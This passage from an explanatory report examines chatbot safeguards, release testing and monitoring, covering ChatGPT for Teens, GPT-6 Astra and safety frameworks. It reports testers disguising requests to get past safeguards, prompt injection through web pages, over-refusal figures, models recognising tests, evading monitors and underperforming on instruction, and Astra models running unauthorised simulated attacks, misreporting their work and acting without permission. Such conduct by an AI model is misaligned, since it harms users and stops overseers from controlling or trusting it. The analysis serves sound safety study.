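| Subject | OpenAI's estimate for real traffic, compared with the August 2025 version of GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations, compared with GPT-4o |
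|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% fewer | 39% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer |

The clinicians' figures are lower, but this doesn't show OpenAI exaggerated. The two columns compare the new model with different older models and use different conversations. The clinicians also disagreed with one another, which makes their figures less certain.

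A bigger weakness is that OpenAI graded its own model. It wrote the guidelines, trained the model to follow them and then used them to mark the answers. GPT-5's score for emotional reliance, as measured by OpenAI's automated grader, rose from 50% to 97%. That could mean users are much safer, or it could partly mean the model has learned to give answers that the grader scores highly. The clinicians are a useful check, but they came from OpenAI's network of advisers.

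Independent results are less favourable. Weeks after OpenAI published its figures, Common Sense Media credited chatbot companies with improvements in suicide prevention but reported systematic failures in handling conditions including psychosis and eating disorders. Its criticism covered four chatbots together, so its findings don't measure the effect of OpenAI's update.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm, formerly the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reached a harsher verdict in November 2026. Its researchers registered four ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds, in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada, and sent 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that 41% of the first answers were harmful. When the researchers disguised the requests that ChatGPT had handled safely, the harmful share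 rose to 82%. If both percentages refer to the same 120 prompts, about seven in ten of the requests first handled safely drew harmful answers once disguised.

This seems to contradict Common Sense Media, which found that ChatGPT for Teens generally didn't give methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. The Center marked an answer as harmful if it contained information that could enable the behaviour, even if it came with a warning or a helpline. This standard is strict but sensible for a 13-year-old. It also shows the main danger of answering only the safe part of a request, which is that the model may include too much.

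OpenAI objected that the Center's method doesn't reflect ordinary use, according to Independent en Español's *ChatGPT escribió una nota suicida para un “adolescente”*. This is true of the 82%, since most teenagers don't usually disguise their requests. The results don't show how many children receive harmful answers, but they suggest a determined child could get one fairly easily. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave alarming advice on drugs, eating disorders to researchers* reported that the same group had classed more than half of 1,200 answers as dangerous in August 2025. The fall to 41% may reflect progress or a different set of prompts.

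### Checking the answer

An output filter can cut off an answer while the model is still writing it. This helps when a user disguises a request, because the answer may be recognisably dangerous even if the question looked innocent. It could also catch a fault Common Sense Media observed, in which ChatGPT refused to role-play a violent scene and then wrote it anyway.

Output filters miss harm that isn't visible in the text. In the tests, ChatGPT's safeguards against romance reliably caught explicit advances, but when a tester asked questions that only a partner would ask, ChatGPT took on that role. Filters that check every answer also add computing costs and can delay the reply.

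Anthropic has published some of the best measurements of filters. In early 2025 it reported on a system that screened messages and answers for help with dangerous weapons. Of 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get round Claude's safeguards, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24%. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and was far cheaper to run. These are also a company's own results, and weapons are easier to filter for than distress, since very few people have an innocent reason to ask for the most dangerous details.

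The US Government Accountability Office tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. All four refused some requests for help with an attack, but investigators got past the safeguards of each within 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. OpenAI later ran the same requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra and found that it refused more of them, though nobody has independently verified this (IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*).

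### Referring people to help

When a user is in crisis, a safe answer may not be enough, and the chatbot can also name a helpline, suggest a doctor or urge the user to tell someone they trust. Common Sense Media measured how often ChatGPT made such referrals before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Testers sent the same 390 mental health prompts in both periods, and three child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of them called for a referral.

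| What the answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis helpline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any helpline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is small enough to be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall in helplines, which was steepest for depression, from 63% to 3%. Answers also became shorter but harder to read, and ChatGPT asked far less often whether the teenager was safe at that moment. The testers acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the teen mode may not be the cause. The cause matters little to a parent, because after the launch ChatGPT still failed to refer the user to any service in more than a quarter of the cases that needed a referral.

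OpenAI told Fried that in its own, larger data, helplines appear more often for users under 18. Both claims could be true, because how often helplines appear doesn't show what share of the teenagers who needed one saw it. ChatGPT also offers help to people who don't need it. It gave a referral for 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that the psychiatrists had judged not to warrant one. Each needless referral takes a few seconds to read, but teenagers who see them constantly may stop reading them.

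### Alerting a parent or friend

An alert goes further than a referral because it notifies another person. If ChatGPT flags a conversation on a linked teen account, OpenAI's staff review it and aim to alert the parent within an hour, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

Common Sense Media linked more than a dozen new teen ChatGPT accounts to parent accounts and used them to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start working about three hours after accounts are linked, and added this to its help pages after seeing the findings. In KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), Tom Siegel, who led the tests, said that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts.

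OpenAI's objection weakens the test considerably, since the testers haven't said how many accounts had passed the three-hour mark. But other results suggest that alerts are unreliable. Before the launch, an older account received one alert three hours after the first crisis message and another three days after it. In the Center's tests, the Irish parent account received two alerts, the British account one, and the American and Canadian accounts none. All three alerts concerned suicide or self-harm, although OpenAI had promised alerts about eating disorders too.

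Human review is a sensible way to avoid frightening parents with false alarms, but it limits how many conversations OpenAI can flag, because even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. If OpenAI flags only the clearest cases to keep the work manageable, it will miss more children. At the launch, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how often the system fails to send an alert when it should, and how many families have linked accounts. Common Sense Media later found that OpenAI had published no safety data for individual features.

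The Family Online Safety Institute's *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026) reports a survey of American families in which 89% of parents and 81% of teenagers who use chatbots said they would find alerts to parents helpful. But a parent can also be the source of the danger. One of Common Sense Media's personas was a 14-year-old with an abusive father, and an alert to him might have made her less safe. Teenagers who know about the alerts may also avoid telling the chatbot that they are in trouble.

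In February 2026, OpenAI announced a trusted contact feature for adults, which lets a user choose someone to be notified if the user seems to need support. It avoids much of this problem because the user picks the person. It can't help people who don't set it up before a crisis or who have nobody to name.

### Limiting use

Time limits address dependence and chatbots' tendency to behave worse in very long conversations, but they are easy to get wrong. Across nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, Common Sense Media saw only two reminders to take a break, both in chats of more than 150 messages. Testers who spent three hours moving between chats saw none, so the software appears to track the length of each chat rather than a teenager's total time on the app.

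A parent can also set Study Hours, during which new chats begin in a mode that gives hints. This mode resembles the version of the chatbot that did not harm exam results in the Turkish school experiment. But pupils can leave it by deleting a short prefix from their message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment in the tests. OpenAI says this flexibility is deliberate. The feature may well help pupils who want to learn, but parents can't rely on it to stop pupils from having ChatGPT do their work.

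A stricter limit could harm some users as well as inconvenience them. Engadget reports that, according to OpenAI, fewer than 2% of teenage users spend more than three hours at a stretch on ChatGPT, so a three-hour cap would affect few people. But some of them might be in distress at night, and a product that shuts down mid-conversation could leave them worse off. The cap would need an exception that at least shows them where to find help.

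### Marking what the chatbot made

The last safeguard is to mark AI output, which can help people identify it after it leaves the product. OpenAI attaches information about an image's origin to the file, and Google adds a hidden pattern, called a watermark, to images and text from Gemini. For text, the software slightly changes how it picks each token, so that a detector with the right key can recognise the pattern. Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2024 that users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally in a trial with about 20 million Gemini answers.

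Marking AI-generated content mainly helps against deception, such as a fake photograph of a candidate. It does little for someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image, because the image humiliates them even with a label. Marks are also easy to remove: a screenshot drops the information stored in the image file, and rewriting a text with another model can remove the pattern that marks it. A missing mark therefore doesn't show that content is genuine, and people who learn to look for marks may trust unmarked fakes more.

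A watermark harms users if others treat it as proof of wrongdoing. In the Family Online Safety Institute's survey, 42% of teenagers said being accused of cheating was a drawback of using chatbots for schoolwork. A watermark can show that Gemini produced a paragraph, but not whether the pupil was allowed to use it.

### How much a second layer adds

Since every safeguard fails sometimes, companies combine them. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and an output filter stops 90% of harmful answers. If the filter does equally well on answers to the requests the model doesn't refuse, 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, of harmful requests get through. But both may fail on the same disguised requests, especially if the developer trained them on similar examples. If the filter stops only half of the answers to requests the model doesn't refuse, 5% × 50%, or 2.5%, get through, five times as many.

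The difference matters more when someone keeps trying. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once at the lower rate and a 92% chance at the higher one. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can suspend an account after several of them. But testing each layer separately and multiplying the results will usually make a product look safer than it is. Testers need to attack the whole system and record which requests get past every layer.

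The layers also block harmless requests. Suppose that 1,000 requests in a million are harmful, and the model wrongly refuses 1% of the others. A filter then wrongly blocks 0.38% of the remaining harmless requests, the increase in refusals Anthropic measured in 2025. Together, the model and the filter would block about 13,700 harmless requests.

| Safeguards | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmless requests blocked |
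|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 50 | 9,990 |
| Model and filter, with independent failures | 5 | 13,748 |
| Model and filter, with shared weaknesses | 25 | 13,748 |

The filter blocks 3,758 more harmless requests. That is about 84 for each additional harmful request it stops if the filter and the model fail independently, or about 150 if they share weaknesses. With the 0.05% false-alarm rate that Anthropic reported in 2026, those numbers fall to about 11 and 20. Reducing false alarms can therefore make a strict safeguard acceptable even if it doesn't catch any more harmful requests.

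The measured rate of over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, depends heavily on which requests researchers test. XSTest, a set of questions published in 2023, includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of these. That rate doesn't apply to all requests, and the 0.05% figure for Claude's overall traffic doesn't show how often nurses, novelists and security researchers get refusals. A company should measure refusals both across all traffic and on harmless requests that sound dangerous, because an overall average can hide that a product is nearly useless to people whose work involves dangerous subjects.

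### Choosing between a milder and a stricter safeguard

A company should use the milder safeguard unless the stricter one prevents enough additional harm to outweigh the additional problems it causes. In the example with shared weaknesses, the filter is worth adding if preventing one harmful answer matters more than avoiding 150 wrongful refusals. Preventing swearing or a rude joke clearly doesn't matter that much, but preventing instructions that could help someone kill themselves or others does, provided that people with a good reason to ask can still get help in some other way.

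The company also needs less evidence for a safeguard that users can easily undo. When an account holder says they are 13, ChatGPT could switch on the teen protections at once and let an adult reverse the change by proving their age. Some adults, such as a novelist writing in a child's voice, would have to prove their age, but far fewer than if OpenAI demanded documents from everyone. Waiting up to two weeks for more signals would spare those adults the trouble but leave a child with weaker protection during that time. Switching at once seems better, at least until OpenAI publishes error rates that show otherwise.

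Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. A ban would spare some of them harmful answers, but it would also take away a tutor and, for some, a source of sound advice. Teenagers could also get round it by registering as adults, and in Common Sense Media's own tests, accounts registered that way never received the teen protections. Until OpenAI can recognise those accounts, a ban could leave teenagers who evade it with less protection than they have now.

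## Testing a model and deciding whether to release it

Before releasing a model, a developer must test how well its safeguards work and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI faced this decision twice in September 2026. It released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, with the strongest hacking abilities restricted. It then cancelled the October release of an update, GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests informed both decisions, but testing can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that a model is safe.

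### What the main kinds of test can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers can easily repeat it, so it is useful for comparing models. But once models score close to 100%, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, and if the answers have leaked into the training data, a high score may only reflect memorization. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried that answers might have leaked, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This is stronger evidence that Astra can carry out such attacks than a low score would have been that it can't, because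 a more skilled tester might have got more out of the model.

OpenAI's older benchmarks for harmful conversations became too easy, so the company now relies on hard cases based on real conversations that its existing models handled badly. These cases show whether a new model has fixed old faults, but they may miss faults that only the new model has. As with OpenAI's mental health tests, the error rates don't represent ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on the model's safety tests, the company also runs these cases without the product's filters, so they measure only the model.

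Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, can uncover weaknesses that no fixed list contains. OpenAI has automated much of this work by training models to attack other models. In one set of tests, half the attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which helps to show whether Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks or has only memorised a defence. Even if every attack fails, a model may still have weaknesses that those attackers didn't find in the time they had. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in web pages and other outside content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures fell from about one attack in 27 to one in 480, a large improvement, but someone who can plant thousands of hostile pages could still succeed repeatedly.

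Trials with human users measure what people achieve with a chatbot, which can differ greatly from what the model achieves alone, as in the British study of medical scenarios. These trials are slow and expensive, and developers have often replaced the model by the time the results appear.

Outside reviewers have less reason than the developer to be lenient, though they depend on the developer for access and time. They can also disagree with the developer and with one another. OpenAI's biological tests showed little change between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. Sequitur Research found large improvements, and another evaluator, SecureBio, found both gains and losses, as the AI blogger thezvi describes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. When competent testers disagree about a dangerous ability, a developer should usually give more weight to the highest credible result,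 since a determined user needs only one method that works.

All these tests depend on somebody thinking of the right scenario. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a test because details such as an implausible company name or an overly convenient chance to misbehave reveal that it is a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often and also exploit loopholes in the tests. Either behavior could hide a dangerous ability or tendency until after release.

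Developers look for signs that a model has recognised a test by reading its chain of thought, the working text it generates before an answer. If that text discusses how a grader will mark the answer, the result deserves less trust. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to deliberately underperform, its monitors failed to detect it. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms without instructions, but it does mean that a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence than it used to be that a test result can be trusted.

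Making tests more realistic helps because real tasks contain fewer clues that they are tests. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its internal use, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the simulation counted only misbehaviour that the monitors caught, and OpenAI's employees use models differently from its customers.

thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised some of the biological tests and held back, which would explain the conflicting results. That is possible, but so is a duller explanation: the evaluators may have measured different skills.

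### What a clean result proves

Suppose a company runs 3,000 independent test conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, the company would find no failures less than one time in 20, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound. When tests find no failures, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

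| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million similar conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column gives upper bounds, not forecasts. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true number could be zero, but the tests can't rule out 1,000. One failure in 3,000 would raise the upper bound only from 0.1% to about 0.16%, so a company with a perfect score has often learned little more than one that found a single fault. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, a company would need about three million tests without a failure, and few companies could have experts check that many answers.

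The arithmetic also assumes that each test provides new information. If a team wrote 30 scenarios and had a language model reword each one 100 times, it might learn little more from the 3,000 results than from 30. With no failures in 30 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%.

Unrepresentative tests cause even bigger errors. Suppose all 3,000 test conversations are short, but 1% of real conversations are very long and the chatbot fails in a fifth of those. The real failure rate is then 0.2%, or 2,000 in a million, which is twice the supposed upper bound. Running more short tests would make the company more confident without making its estimate more accurate.

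Repeated testing can be misleading. If developers fix every failure and then rerun the same questions, a clean result mainly shows that they fixed those failures. They need tests that nobody used while improving the model.

### Whether a model adds to the danger

A model may pass a difficult biology exam without making a biological attack any more likely, because an attacker also needs practical skill and could find much of the same information elsewhere. Measuring marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds, requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

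In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and assessors judged the results without knowing who had used a model.

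Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, the results are compatible with a rate between about 1.6% and 17% for people with a model. This evidence is far from enough to conclude that AI gives novices no help.

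Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, although the range was 0.74 to 2.62 and the researchers devised the analysis after the trial. The models were least useful for molecular cloning, where they often gave incorrect genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

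The trial was too small to be conclusive. Researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. The models also date from mid-2025, and several generations have followed. The trial is good evidence that those models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but offers little reassurance about today's models or about what a trained biologist could do with one.

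Marginal risk also depends on the baseline a company chooses. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors. Each release can then look harmless because it is only slightly riskier than what rivals already offer. But if ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10%, the risk rises about 2.6-fold in total. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without chatbots, avoids this problem.

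### How safety frameworks tie abilities to safeguards

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. It is meant to set the conditions for release before a finished product and a launch date make it tempting to relax them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model that reaches the High threshold in one of these areas needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of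 attack on such targets given only a general goal.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels in much the same way. When a model reaches one, the company is supposed to protect the weights against theft and restrict dangerous uses. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy traditionally matched dangerous abilities with AI Safety Levels, which were sets of security and misuse safeguards, and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.

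Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps, which set out planned improvements, and on risk reports about its models. It also weakened the promise to pause. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer halt development for lack of adequate safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The argument is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the new promise doesn't apply when a rival is close behind, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Outsiders may learn more about Anthropic's risks from the reports, but the reports are no substitute for a commitment to stop.

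Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025, before this rewrite, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore can't be blamed on the immaturity of the field.

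Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies often defined thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" but gave no measurable conditions. Their frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say. Outsiders can't check whether a company has kept commitments this vague. The scores measure only what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what they do, and another team might have weighted the criteria differently.

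A company might set a quantified threshold, such as not releasing a model that adds more than one chance in 100,000 a year of an attack that kills 1,000 people (these figures are invented). Companies can fairly object that nobody can estimate such a probability well. The biology trial couldn't even show whether models helped or hindered novices. But a company that leaves out the figure still has to judge how much risk to accept, and publishing a figure would let outsiders notice if it later accepted more. Where even a rough figure is impossible, the company's framework can at least specify which test result would trigger a safeguard and what result the safeguard must then achieve before the model is released.

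### Safety cases

Deciding whether to release a model takes more than test scores. Developers can also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. For a chatbot that answers questions about children's medicines, the argument might be that it gives a wrong dose less than once in 10,000 answers, that parents see a prompt to check the bottle, and that pharmacists will review enough real answers to notice if the error rate rises. Critics can then challenge whichever step looks weakest.

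Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that developers of advanced models typically use. Developers making an inability argument claim that the model can't do the dangerous thing. Those making a control argument accept that it can, but claim that filters, monitoring and restricted access will prevent harm. Those making an alignment argument claim that the model is unlikely to attempt the harmful action.

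The argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm is the simplest to defend, but developers lose that argument as models improve. Once OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, it had to rely on arguments about control and alignment, which can fail together. A model that recognises tests may look better aligned than it is, and if it can also keep its intentions out of its chain of thought, monitors may miss its misbehaviour. A good safety case would have to explain why both arguments are unlikely to fail at once, instead of treating each as a backup for the other.

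### Staged access

A developer can also release a model to a small group first and expand access as evidence accumulates. Suppose a chatbot fails in 0.1% of conversations, the rate that 3,000 clean tests couldn't rule out. A full release with a million conversations would produce about 1,000 failures. Starting with 1% of that traffic would produce about ten, and the chance of seeing none is roughly one in 22,000, so the developer would almost certainly discover the problem after a hundredth of the harm.

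Releasing a model to a small group first works only if somebody notices the failures and the first users resemble the later ones. Vetted security professionals are unlikely to include many criminals, so a trial without incidents among them is weak evidence about misuse after a general release. The trial can still show whether the model oversteps its instructions during legitimate work. The delay also leaves defenders outside the first group waiting for a tool that could help them find flaws in their own systems.

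### GPT-6 Astra: release with restrictions

In early August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which it was still developing. Further tests showed that Astra had them. It built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control of the system. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards.

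OpenAI had to guard against criminals who might use Astra and against unauthorised actions by Astra. To limit misuse, it trained the model to refuse more requests, added filters and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not refuse the other 8.5%, so OpenAI still needed the filters and account limits. To limit unauthorised actions, OpenAI added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. These monitors can stop a task, and OpenAI accepted that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

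OpenAI expanded access to Astra in stages. A limited set of organisations received it on 3 September, and *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reported that it was reaching Business and Pro customers a day later. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the ordinary version could help with defensive tasks, such as checking code for weaknesses, but blocked the creation of exploits. At first, only a small group of testers could use the advanced cyber abilities. Defenders in a programme called Daybreak were to get access later.

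The evidence on unauthorised actions was less settled. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. (Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave 48% for what appears to be a closely related measure.) But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

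Both results can be right. OpenAI modelled its exercise on an incident in July, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, so a perfect score may show that OpenAI fixed that fault. The British result suggests that similar faults remained in other settings. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

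The decision to release Astra was reasonable given the risk of misuse, since OpenAI had identified the dangerous ability, restricted it and kept the power to tighten access. It was harder to justify given the risk of Astra itself taking unauthorised actions, because OpenAI relied heavily on monitors that Astra could sometimes evade when testers told it to. On 29 September OpenAI nevertheless put the model to a riskier use, as the basis for its always-on personal agents, called dots.

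### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The update was better at persisting with difficult tasks, which reduced what the company calls "model laziness". But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately and tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. It also carried on with projects without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and describing its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

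These faults are related to the improvement, because a model that gives up less easily is more useful for tricky calculations but also more dangerous when it lacks permission to do something. A company that judged the model only by how many tasks it completed would have counted some of this misbehaviour as success.

The cancellation shows that internal tests can stop a commercially important product, which is better evidence of a working process than any promise in a framework. But OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the summer's incidents and still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so tests might not stop a product in other circumstances.

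OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, which is a different model from GPT-6.1 Terra, the subject of a system card in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. The new model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and was the first that OpenAI released to customers after finding that it met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The public version will not do everything the model can do, because OpenAI planned to reduce cyber refusals only for a small, separately approved group. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* misses this difference when it claims that the release put abilities on open sale that OpenAI had reserved for vetted security teams two weeks earlier. However, the difference depends on the refusals working, and OpenAI found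 that the new model had become easier to trick before it adjusted them.

About a week later, OpenAI released a version of GPT-6.2 for everyday conversation to ChatGPT's paying subscribers, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. It also meets the Critical threshold, and it refuses slightly more of the legitimate requests in difficult tests. OpenAI hadn't set a date for releasing it to free users.

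On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, which resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 from release. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading the monitors in some of them. GPT-6.2 may have misreported its work much less often than GPT-6.1 did, in which case OpenAI applied its standard consistently. But Jain described that standard only in words. To know whether GPT-6.2 met the standard or OpenAI lowered it, outsiders would need both models' failure rates and the highest rate OpenAI would accept.

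## Monitoring after release and responding to incidents

Once a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra reaches the public, people use it in ways its testers never tried, and the company keeps changing the product around it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, each combining many small adjustments. Users also relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, a use OpenAI admitted had not been a primary focus. A sound release decision may therefore become wrong within months.

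### What a company can watch

| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | Privacy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and ratings | Faults that annoy users | Faults that users enjoy, such as flattery | A useful complaint includes the conversation, which may describe other people |
| Sampled conversations | Unexpected uses and subtle faults | Rare faults | Staff may read intimate material; deleted chats and users who opt out are missing |
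| Automated classifiers | Changes across all traffic | Harms that nobody built a classifier for | Software scans everyone, and nearly everyone is innocent |
| Abuse reports | Harm to people who don't use the product | Victims who never find out | Victims must hand over the material that hurt them |
| Outside researchers | Faults the company overlooked or ignored | Most of what happens in private chats | They depend on public posts, donated logs or test accounts |

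Reading samples works poorly for rare faults, because someone who reads 1,000 random conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in 10,000. Classifiers can cover far more conversations. Their false alarms make them unreliable for counting people in distress, but they are better at detecting change. Suppose a classifier flags 1.14% of a million conversations on Monday and 1.19% of a million on Tuesday, after an update. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so somebody should look at what changed, even if most flags on both days are wrong. The update may only have altered the chatbot's style in a way that causes more false alarms, which a person can check by reading a few dozen flagged conversations.

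Privacy protections also limit what a company can do about a fault it finds. If models classify conversations, as they did in Anthropic's study, staff don't have to read everything users write. But if a company removes the link between a conversation and an account, it can't later warn the person who received dangerous advice. A reasonable compromise is to keep that link for a short time, restrict who can use it, and record each use. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor what people do with their own copies.

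A company should doubt its monitoring if it regularly learns of faults from journalists, if its dashboards show only satisfaction and engagement, or if its safety team stays the same size while the product grows. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites press reports of internal documents indicating that the team responsible for preventing major harms from xAI's chatbot Grok had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million late that year. Both figures are uncertain, but even a team ten times larger would have had about three million users per member.

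### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI wanted this update to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Its reinforcement learning already scored each answer on several measures, called reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often points to a real mistake, but training a model to earn thumbs-up ratings can encourage sycophancy.

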